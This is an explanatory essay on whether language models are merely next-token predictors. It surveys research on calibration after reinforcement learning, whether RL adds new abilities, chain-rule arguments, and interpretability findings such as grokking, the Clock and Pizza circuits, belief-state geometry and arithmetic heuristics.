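A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be correct. Calibration is a good test of how reward training changes the probabilities, because the probabilities that minimise prediction loss don't generally maximise reward. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, answer A to some kind of question is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Cross-entropy loss is lowest if the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Sampling answers with those probabilities would earn an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while always answering A would earn 0.6. Reward without a penalty therefore favours more certainty than the evidence justifies.

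The best-known early report of the effect is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for finding that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves, and adds that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended the test to open-ended questions. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so they sampled many answers to each question from the model, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Instruction-tuned versions were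 not reliably calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why training on prediction should produce calibration without explicitly aiming for it. If a model assigned 70% probability to answers that were right only 60% of the time, shifting some probability away from those answers would lower its loss, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. The model can only make this shift if it can predict from the start which answer it is likely to reach, which may be why step-by-step reasoning harms calibration. They prove only part of this argument, but the experiments agree with it.

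Training on checkable answers seems to worsen calibration, as RLHF does. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on a competition for strong school students. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error, already large, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) offers one reason why such training doesn't correct poor calibration. Nearly all the responses sampled from the starting models already ended in a confident decision, so there were no well-calibrated responses to reinforce.

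### New abilities, or better selection?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or mainly selects among those the base model already has. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the base model, given enough attempts, solves everything the tuned model solves, training has probably just made good answers more frequent.

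Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that tuned models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (k = 1), but that base models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its tuned version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's working on 25 problems it rarely solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar check on 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, though the researchers also found that longer training produced a modest but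 real improvement in reasoning.

The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks where later steps depend on earlier ones. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool, where the second search depended on the results of the first. Out of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the original had failed in all 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. They call this a real expansion, but the numbers are small. On 100 mathematics problems outside its training, the trained model gained three and lost three, so differences of a few problems can arise by chance.

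Results on whether reinforcement learning helps models combine skills are mixed. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that training on a number puzzle carried over to larger puzzles and to solutions with unfamiliar structures. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a small model trained on two-part problems reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill at chaining problems only if earlier training had included some chained examples. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the outcome depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task, which seems the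 most reasonable reading of these results.

The dispute is partly about how many attempts to allow when judging what a base model can do. A language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, so a base model can produce any response given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues accept this and rely on successes within about a thousand attempts.

Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities matters less for the label "next-token predictor" than one might expect. In the worked example, selection alone raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.86. A model can therefore get all its abilities from pretraining and still have output probabilities that no longer match the text it learned from.

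### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski and colleagues give two arguments that language models are more than next-token predictors. One is that a thing's function can change if people later optimise it for something else. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds to make it a better one. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and many people use it as a lubricant. Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer, because there is little sign that the company has changed it to lubricate better. Developers do optimise language models to answer questions and give advice, so the models are like Play-Doh.

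This argument is strongest for reinforcement learning, because the objective changes. It also implies, plausibly, that a base model is still a next-token predictor when somebody uses it to answer questions, since, as with WD-40, the new use involves no further optimisation. The verdict on WD-40 is less secure. If the company keeps making the product because customers want a lubricant, one could argue that lubricating has become part of its function even though the formula hasn't changed. The argument is about what a model is for, which belongs to the "why" half of Marr's computational level, and not about how the model works inside.

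Their other argument is that "just next-token prediction" leaves some of what a model can do unexplained. Suppose one model is trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why the first knows who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not how to whisk an egg. A defender of the label can easily reply that one model predicts baseball text and the other predicts baking text. That explains the difference quite well, but only by specifying the kind of text, which the label doesn't do. The example therefore counts against the word "just" but not against calling the models predictors.

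They support the point with an analogy to the gene's-eye view in biology, the view that natural selection acts only on genes. Critics of that view distinguish replicators, which are copied, from interactors, such as organisms, which interact with their environment and succeed or fail as wholes. Explaining evolution requires both replicators and interactors. Similarly, Grzankowski and colleagues argue that an account of how a model assembles tokens leaves out the organisation of the sentences and paragraphs it assembles.

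The analogy fits reinforcement learning better than pretraining, because reinforcement learning usually scores the whole response, while pretraining gives every token its own correct answer. The tokens in a response become more or less probable along with it, as genes spread or vanish with the organisms that carry them. The reweighting formula has the same form as a standard model of selection, in which a type's new share of a population is its old share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. Grzankowski and colleagues also cite attention, but that is weaker support, because base models also use attention to predict.

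### Does the base network still do most of the work?

A defender of the label "next-token predictor" could argue that reinforcement learning only adds a thin layer to a predictor. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this argument, but they also show its weakness, because a small share of changed tokens produced most of the improvement. They tested a base model and its tuned version on 120 hard competition problems. The base model solved 10.0% of them on an average attempt, and the tuned model solved 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the tuned model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the full improvement.

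So the base model can write about 96% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. But making it more decisive doesn't produce the other 4%. When the researchers used the base model's top token wherever the two models disagreed, and kept the tuned model's usual opening word, "Alright", accuracy reached only 14.7%, compared with 13.2% with "Alright" alone. They also tried sharpening the base model's distribution by raising its probabilities to the fourth power, which brought no consistent gain on these problems.

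Sharpening and reward can move the probability of a correct answer in opposite directions. If all the wrong answers in the worked example were a single answer with probability 0.9, sharpening would lower the correct answer's probability from 0.1 to about 0.0002, because it favours whatever was already likely. Rewarding correct answers would raise that probability to 0.86.

Counting tokens is also a poor way to measure how much each model contributes to a solution. Most tokens finish a word, phrase or line of algebra that has already begun, and two competent models will agree on them. The tokens borrowed from the tuned model changed what the base model wrote afterwards so much that its responses nearly doubled in length. The tuned model's grammar and most of its mathematics do come from pretraining, and its behaviour still shows some habits from next-token prediction. But where the two models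 differ, the tuned model chooses the continuation that reinforcement learning rewarded over the one that pretraining made more likely.

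## How much does accurate prediction tell us about the algorithm?

Even if a language model gave every possible continuation of every text exactly the right probability, many different procedures could produce those probabilities. All of them would have to preserve any information about the text so far that affects the probabilities of what comes next.

### Any distribution can come out one token at a time

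People sometimes argue that a system which emits one token at a time can't be working towards anything beyond the next token. The chain rule shows that this doesn't follow. Take any process that writes finite strings, however it does so, and let an end marker close each string. For any opening stretch of text, one can add up the probabilities of all the strings that begin with it. The right probability for the next token is then

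P(next token | text so far) = P(string begins with the text so far plus that token) / P(string begins with the text so far)

A program that draws tokens one by one from these probabilities produces every string exactly as often as the original process did, because when we multiply the fractions for a whole string, each denominator cancels the numerator before it.

Suppose a writer tosses a coin to choose between "an apple fell" and "a pear fell", and so knows the fruit before writing "an" or "a". A perfect next-token predictor gives "an" and "a" a probability of 1/2 each, then gives probability 1 to "apple" after "an" and to "pear" after "a". Its sentences have the same distribution as the writer's, whether or not it chose a fruit before producing the article.

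The chain rule guarantees that the right probabilities exist, but they may be very hard to compute. For example, a program can pick two large prime numbers, multiply them, and print the product followed by the two primes, all in a fraction of a second. But predicting the primes after reading only the product requires factoring it, and nobody knows a fast way to do this on an ordinary computer. Predicting a text can therefore require more computation than writing it did.

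### Adding on a clock

Modular addition, a simple arithmetic task, shows how different two equally accurate procedures can be. The task is to add two numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number, and keep only the remainder. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, gives an example in which numbers are added and the answer is the remainder after division by 5. The training set has three sums: 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. One program could store these three answers and return 0 for every other pair. Another could add the numbers and take the remainder. Both have zero loss on the training set, so accuracy there can't distinguish them. Their accuracy differs on new pairs such as 2 + 2, where the first returns 0 and the second correctly returns 4.

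In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. It got nearly all the unseen pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

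The trained network did not add by carrying digits, or by looking up sums. It used trigonometry. Its embedding placed each number a on a circle, at the angle w × a, where w is 2πk/113 and the whole number k is how many times the numbers wind round the circle. The network stored this position as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Its middle layers then combined the positions of the two inputs, using identities that many people learn at school:

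cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

These are the coordinates of the point for a + b. A sum above 112 wraps around the circle, so the network needs no separate step to find the remainder. Finally, the network gave each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

A single circle gives the correct answer only a small lead. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side of it score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The network used five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

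The best evidence that the network works like this comes from changing its parts. When Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 of its 512 middle-layer neurons with trigonometric formulas, its accuracy stayed the same and its loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the neurons' activations that the output stage uses (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

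Nanda and colleagues also tracked how the method developed. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs. The researchers also measured how well the network did on the training pairs when they removed the five frequencies from its output. Removing them made little difference at first, but did more and more damage during the flat period, because the network was moving from stored answers to trigonometry while doing just as well on the training pairs as before.

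Prediction loss on the training pairs was already close to zero, so it didn't drive this change. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a part of training that constantly shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need only small ones. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than thousands of memorised answers do. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never learned to answer the unseen pairs. When trained on a larger share of the pairs, the networks improved on training pairs and unseen pairs together. The algorithm a network learns therefore depends on the task, the amount of data and the details of training.

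### Clock or Pizza?

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) hypothesises that only two families of circuits matter for the loss in modular addition, those that memorise and those that generalise. Networks that generalise perfectly may still use different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and reported at least two methods that gave perfect accuracy. They call one the Clock, which is the method Nanda and colleagues found, and the other the Pizza.

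The Pizza method also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 6 + 10 all come to 4 o'clock, and their halfway points all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the halfway point is on. The method is named after the slices these lines make when they divide the disc.

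This method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the clock face, so their halfway point is the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some are close to it. In the formulas for the score of a candidate c, the weakness appears as an extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

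Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is near zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of the circles from a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. It failed at exactly the distances between a and b where the formula gives scores near zero. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%.

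The network's design seemed to determine which method it learned. The Clock has to multiply numbers that come from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only additions and absolute values, which are easy for the other layers. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a setting that ran from 0, where attention was the same for every input, to 1, where it worked normally. As the setting rose, networks switched quite abruptly from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at higher settings. Some appeared to use both methods at once. Many used neither, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added.

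Other researchers dispute this account. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the published Clock and Pizza networks and studied how groups of neurons responded together, rather than one neuron at a time. In both networks, over 99% of the variation in such a group lay in two dimensions, and the inputs formed the same disc, the shape one gets by adding two points on a circle. They found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. In one design, where the network received its two numbers side by side instead of already added together, the inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Because the disc is a flattened torus, they treat the two shapes as one family.

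A formula's fit to a network's scores doesn't establish which algorithm the network uses, either. Zhong and colleagues found that, for each circle in their Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. But *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that Clock-type formulas account for 81% of the variation in artificial scores generated purely by the Pizza formula, so a fairly good fit is weak evidence that a network uses the formula. By Zhong and colleagues' measure of how much the scores depend on the distance between a and b, the networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* are clearly Clock-like. This shows that some networks have Clock-like outputs, but not that they contain a Clock.

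*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the findings, arguing that all these networks follow one abstract strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in all the sets. McCracken and colleagues compare the different circuits to versions of a search program that follow the same plan but store their lists differently.

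On this view, whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description includes. This seems right, but we still can't infer the algorithm from accuracy alone. Researchers found even the abstract strategy by examining the networks' internals, and a complete table of 3,481 sums would have been just as accurate.

Examining a network's internals can also mislead. Researchers applied the mathematical tools that had worked for modular addition to networks that had learned modular multiplication, and saw a dense jumble of frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they were using the wrong coordinates. With remainders after division by 5, for example, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1. Since 3 is the third power and 4 is the second, their product is the fifth power, 32, which leaves a remainder of 2, as does 12. When the numbers are listed in the order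 of these powers, multiplication becomes addition on a circle, and the network's frequencies become few and tidy. A mechanism that looks like a mass of stored associations may therefore be a simple procedure that nobody has yet described in suitable terms.

### A description that fits every model

Some mathematical descriptions of language models are true whatever procedure the models use. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024), Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues prove that any language model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context is equivalent to a Markov chain. The state is the entire context, since the model's probabilities for the next token depend on nothing else. Adding that token, and dropping the oldest one if the context is full,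 gives the next state.

N-gram models are Markov chains too, but their state is only the last few words. A large language model's state is the whole context, so it can give Chomsky's "fiddles" the right probability after any number of "evers" that fits in the context.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the chain also has about 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The observable universe contains perhaps 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write down the chain's table of probabilities or look anything up in it.

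Zekri and colleagues stress that they leave the internal structure of the model open. Their result applies to a transformer, to any other network with the same inputs and outputs, and to an imaginary lookup table with a row for every context, much like the conversing machine the philosopher Ned Block described. It would even apply to a person at a keyboard whose choice of the next token depended only on the last 1,000 tokens. Calling a language model "just a Markov chain" correctly describes what its output depends on, but doesn't explain how it gets from the context to the probabilities.

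Describing a language model as a Markov chain has uses. A toy model with two tokens and a context of three has only 14 states, so Zekri and colleagues could display the whole table. Markov chain theory also predicts that if a model keeps generating text for long enough, the influence of the prompt fades and the frequencies of different contexts settle to fixed values. In the toy model this took about 300 steps at the normal setting for randomness and about 30 at a higher one, while at a low setting it had not happened after a million. These are real predictions, but only about the long-run behaviour of the text.

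The table is too large for GPT-3 to have stored a separate set of probabilities for each context. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero entries at about 10 to the power of 9,632, whereas GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 500 billion tokens. It must compute the probabilities from something much more compact that many contexts share. That might still be a blend of surface statistics, so the table's size doesn't refute the mechanism reading of "statistical".

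### What a perfect predictor must keep track of

Accurate prediction limits what can happen inside a system. The even process, a standard example from the mathematics of prediction, shows how. It has two hidden states, A and B, and emits a 0 or a 1 at each step. In state A, it either emits 0 and stays in A or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. In the resulting string, such as 0110011110, the 1s between two 0s always come in runs of even length.

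An observer who has seen a 0 can know the state from then on. After 0111, the process must be in state B, so the next symbol is certain to be 1. After 01111 it must be in state A, so the next symbol is 1 with probability 1/2.

Now suppose a predictor works like an n-gram model, with a table of what followed each possible sequence of the last k symbols. If the window contains a 0, the table gives the right answer. If it contains only 1s, the table can't show whether the run so far is odd or even. The process spends two thirds of its time in A and one third in B. A window of 1s with even length leaves those proportions unchanged, so the best estimate for the next 1 is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. A window of 1s with odd length makes the two states equally likely, so the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. But the true probability is always 1/2 or 1. A longer window doesn't solve the problem,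 because a long enough run of 1s can still fill it.

The only other information needed for perfect prediction is whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. A system with this information outperforms a table with a million rows. A perfect predictor must have it in some form, so we can infer something about the inside of the system from its accuracy.

Accurate prediction does not by itself tell us what steps a system takes. To track whether a run of 1s is odd or even, one system could keep a single bit and flip it at every 1. Another could recount the whole run each time and check whether the total is even. A third could subtract the position of the last 0 from the current position and check whether the difference is even. The second and third methods would suit a transformer, which can use its whole context at once. All three give the same probabilities as long as the last 0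 is in their input.

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, generalizes this. It groups pasts that give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Each group is a causal state, a slightly misleading name because the definition involves only predictions, not causes or interventions. Once a 0 has appeared, the even process has two causal states, one for pasts with an even number of 1s since the last 0 (including none) and one for pasts with an odd number. Ku and colleagues make a similar point in statistical terms when they describe next-token prediction as extracting a "predictive sufficient statistic", a summary of the context that keeps everything relevant to what comes next.

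The definition refers to everything that could follow. Pretraining scores only the next token, but a model has to track more than that to keep predicting well, as Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. In one of their examples, a process repeats a pattern of three symbols: a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 can work out that the random symbol comes next, so a 0 has probability 1/2. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the next symbol is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, and these are equally likely, so a 0 again has probability 1/2. Although the two pasts give the same prediction for the next symbol, they give different predictions for the symbol after that: a 0 is certain after the first past and has a probability of only 1/4 after the second. A system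 that treated the two pasts as the same would get this later prediction wrong.

This argument is rigorous for a recurrent network, which keeps only a summary of earlier tokens. A transformer can still access those tokens, so it could in principle discard a distinction at one position and recompute it at the next. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's implications are much less obvious for transformers, and they treat the claim there as a hypothesis to test.

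### Belief states inside transformers

Even an ideal observer often can't be sure of the hidden state. The observer has a belief state, a probability for each hidden state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each new symbol. In the even process, an observer who has seen nothing gives A a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3. After a single 1, the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/2. After a second, they return to 2/3 and 1/3, and they keep alternating with each further 1 until a 0 makes A certain. The table's estimates of 2/3 and 3/4 come from these two belief states.

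If a process has three hidden states, one can draw a belief state as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for equal probabilities. Shai and colleagues chose a process, Mess3, whose belief states form a fractal in the triangle, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They trained a transformer to predict the next symbol the process would produce, then recorded its residual stream, the running list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Using linear regression to look for the belief states, they found a plane in the 64-dimensional space in which the recorded values formed the same fractal.

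Regression can find patterns that aren't there, so they ran several checks. The fractal appeared gradually during training and became more accurate as the loss fell. It still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each input was paired with the wrong one, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

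For Mess3, the belief states are closely tied to the next-token probabilities, which any good predictor has to represent, so a second process provides a better test. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same, and repeats. No single symbol gives any information about any other single symbol, so a table of symbol pairs would be useless for prediction. An ideal observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol.

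The transformer represented these belief states differently. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between each pair inside the network. Distances between the ideal belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%. So the network represented distinctions that did not affect its immediate output. The full set of distinctions appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. This fits the theory, since the last layer needs only the information relevant to predicting the next token.

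Shai and colleagues report that Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks trained on the same processes. They also describe a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the three-bit process perfectly but doesn't represent the belief states linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require the linear layout, though trained networks tend to develop it. As with the even process, accurate prediction determines what information the network must hold but not the form it takes.

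The evidence is thinner for ordinary language. In a study cited by Shai and colleagues, Koyena Pal and others found that single internal states of a model trained on natural text contain information about several future tokens, and that tokens further ahead are easiest to predict from the middle layers. We would expect this if such models keep more information than they need to predict the next token, but it doesn't show that they keep anything like complete belief states.

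### Imperfect models and unused information

The theorems describe perfect predictors. Real language models are not perfect, and a crude method can come very close to perfect on average. In the even process, a table that predicts from the last ten symbols gives exactly the right probabilities except when all ten are 1s, which happens about once in 32 steps. Its average loss is 0.468, compared with 0.462 for a perfect predictor. The table has not learned the rule, but someone who saw only the average might well miss this, because the failure shows only on long runs of 1s. Similarly, a language model's low loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about how it handles cases that are rare in ordinary text.

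Scale is another difficulty. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, the hidden state would have to include everything about the writer, the subject and the situation that affects what comes next. A full belief state would need far more numbers than the residual stream contains, so a model could hold only a compressed version. Nobody knows what that version would keep, and nobody can compute the ideal belief states for comparison.

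Shai and colleagues also note that one can describe any collection of token sequences as the output of a process with hidden states, if the process can have infinitely many states and can change over time. By itself, "it tracks the hidden states of its data" therefore risks being another description that fits everything, as "Markov chain" does. It is informative only when someone can specify the states in advance and check for them, as in these experiments.

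A network may contain information that it doesn't use. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Davies and Khakzar warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise the right answers, so its accuracy may reflect the probe rather than the network. A linear probe tested on new data, like the regression Shai and colleagues used, reduces this risk. But even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present.

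The embedding in Nanda and colleagues' addition transformer contained six frequencies, but the later layers made significant use of only five. A probe could have read a number's position on the circle for the sixth frequency, and a researcher might then have included that circle in an account of how the network adds. Nanda and colleagues could tell which frequencies mattered because they removed them and measured how much worse the network performed. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the belief states in this way, and they say they don't yet know whether their transformers contain a circuit that carries out Bayesian updating.

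## What algorithms have been found inside language models?

As a claim about mechanism, "statistical" means that a language model works by combining stored surface statistics. Researchers need more specific evidence than the model's training objective or its accuracy to tell whether this is true.

The mechanism reading gains support if a model does well on strings that were common in its training text but badly on new combinations of familiar parts. It also does if researchers can find a stored link between particular words and a particular continuation, and removing that link disrupts that continuation and little else.

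The view that a model only reproduces the usual continuations loses support if the model succeeds where those continuations are wrong, or if the network computes and uses a quantity that the text never states, such as the number of letters so far in a line. To test for such use, researchers replace the network's internal value for the quantity with a different value. If the output changes to match, the network was using the quantity.

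Comparing accuracy on common and rare strings is the weakest of these tests, because a network with a general procedure may still have learned it better for common inputs. Higher accuracy on common strings therefore doesn't prove that the network looks them up.

### How often do n-gram rules match a transformer?

The simplest way to look for surface statistics is to compare a transformer's predictions with counts from its own training text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) does this with a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. Its rules for predicting the next token from the counts are more flexible than an ordinary n-gram model. Each rule uses up to seven of the most recent tokens, and each of those tokens can be kept, dropped, or replaced by a wildcard that matches any token.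 After "the tired dog", one rule uses the counts of what followed exactly those words. Another uses the counts of what followed "the", any word, and "dog", which include text that followed "the brown dog" and "the furry dog".

The transformer's top token matched the best-fitting rule's 79% of the time on stories outside the training set. For a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

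These figures are high partly because of how Nguyen chose the rules. For each token, Nguyen compared the transformer's prediction with those of several hundred rules and picked the closest. A single method fixed in advance, which used the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that occurred in the training text, matched the transformer only 57% of the time. That is lower than the 70% of the time that the transformer correctly predicted the next token of the actual story.

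Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but do not explain them, because nobody can say in advance which rule will fit. Much of the transformer's computation could go into whatever corresponds to choosing the rule. The comparison also covers only outputs, and two good predictors of simple stories will often agree. For example, after "Roxy loved to", both the transformer and the closest rule predicted "play", as many people would.

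The study shows that simple statistics matter during training. The transformer's predictions first came to resemble those of rules that use short contexts. They later moved away from those of rules using four tokens or fewer, but kept getting closer to those of rules using six or seven. Nguyen doubts that such rules could explain how the strongest models handle, for example, a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. Nguyen suggests that a large model might instead apply similar rules to categories of words, but those would no longer be surface statistics in the narrow sense.

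### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models solve short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". The models are Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Llama 3 treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the entire answer in one step, without writing out any working.

They located the relevant components by activation patching. They ran a model on "226 − 68 =", but replaced one component's output with what it had produced for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made 158 less probable or 38 more probable, the component counted as relevant. In Llama 3 8B, the relevant components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. A few attention components copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where about 200 neurons (1.5%)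 in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the answer.

Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to patterns such as the first number being even. No single neuron produced the answer, but together they could. If one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those from 130 to 165, and a third raises those ending in 8, then 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

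Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems the type should help with, and by less on other problems. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their patterns matched the problem, reduced accuracy to almost zero.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" concludes that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. The errors of Llama 3 8B fit this account. The problems it got wrong matched more heuristics on average than the problems it got right, but the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less total support, which is not how a program that carried digits would fail.

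### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and reported that the models do use an algorithm. They tested the models on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

In all three models, the internal state for a number combined a position on a line with positions on four circles, which had periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's position on the period-10 circle gives its last digit, and its position on the period-2 circle shows whether it is odd or even. A line and a circle together make a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full combination a generalised helix.

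They used another form of patching to test whether GPT-J uses the helix. Given "12 + 30 =", for example, they replaced the model's state for 12 with the state that the helix formula gives for 45, and measured how much the score of 75 rose. Across many such swaps, the score of the new answer rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real recorded state. A polynomial formula with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

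Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the final position. Layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers. The researchers identify this as the Clock, the method that Nanda and colleagues proposed for small networks trained on modular addition. But they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, which is where the Clock differs from rivals such as the Pizza. So although they have good evidence that the models build a helix for the sum, their evidence that the models use the Clock to build it is much weaker.

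### Are the heuristics and the helix rivals?

The two accounts may describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to the sum's position on the circle of period 10 will be active for sums with certain last digits, so it will look like a last-digit heuristic. A neuron that responds to the sum's position on the line, or on the circle of period 100, may look like a range heuristic. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that formulas built from the line and the circles could replace the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons and keep about 75% of their performance. If the two accounts do describe the same neurons, the disagreement is partly about whether many small, imprecise operations that fit a common plan should be called an algorithm.

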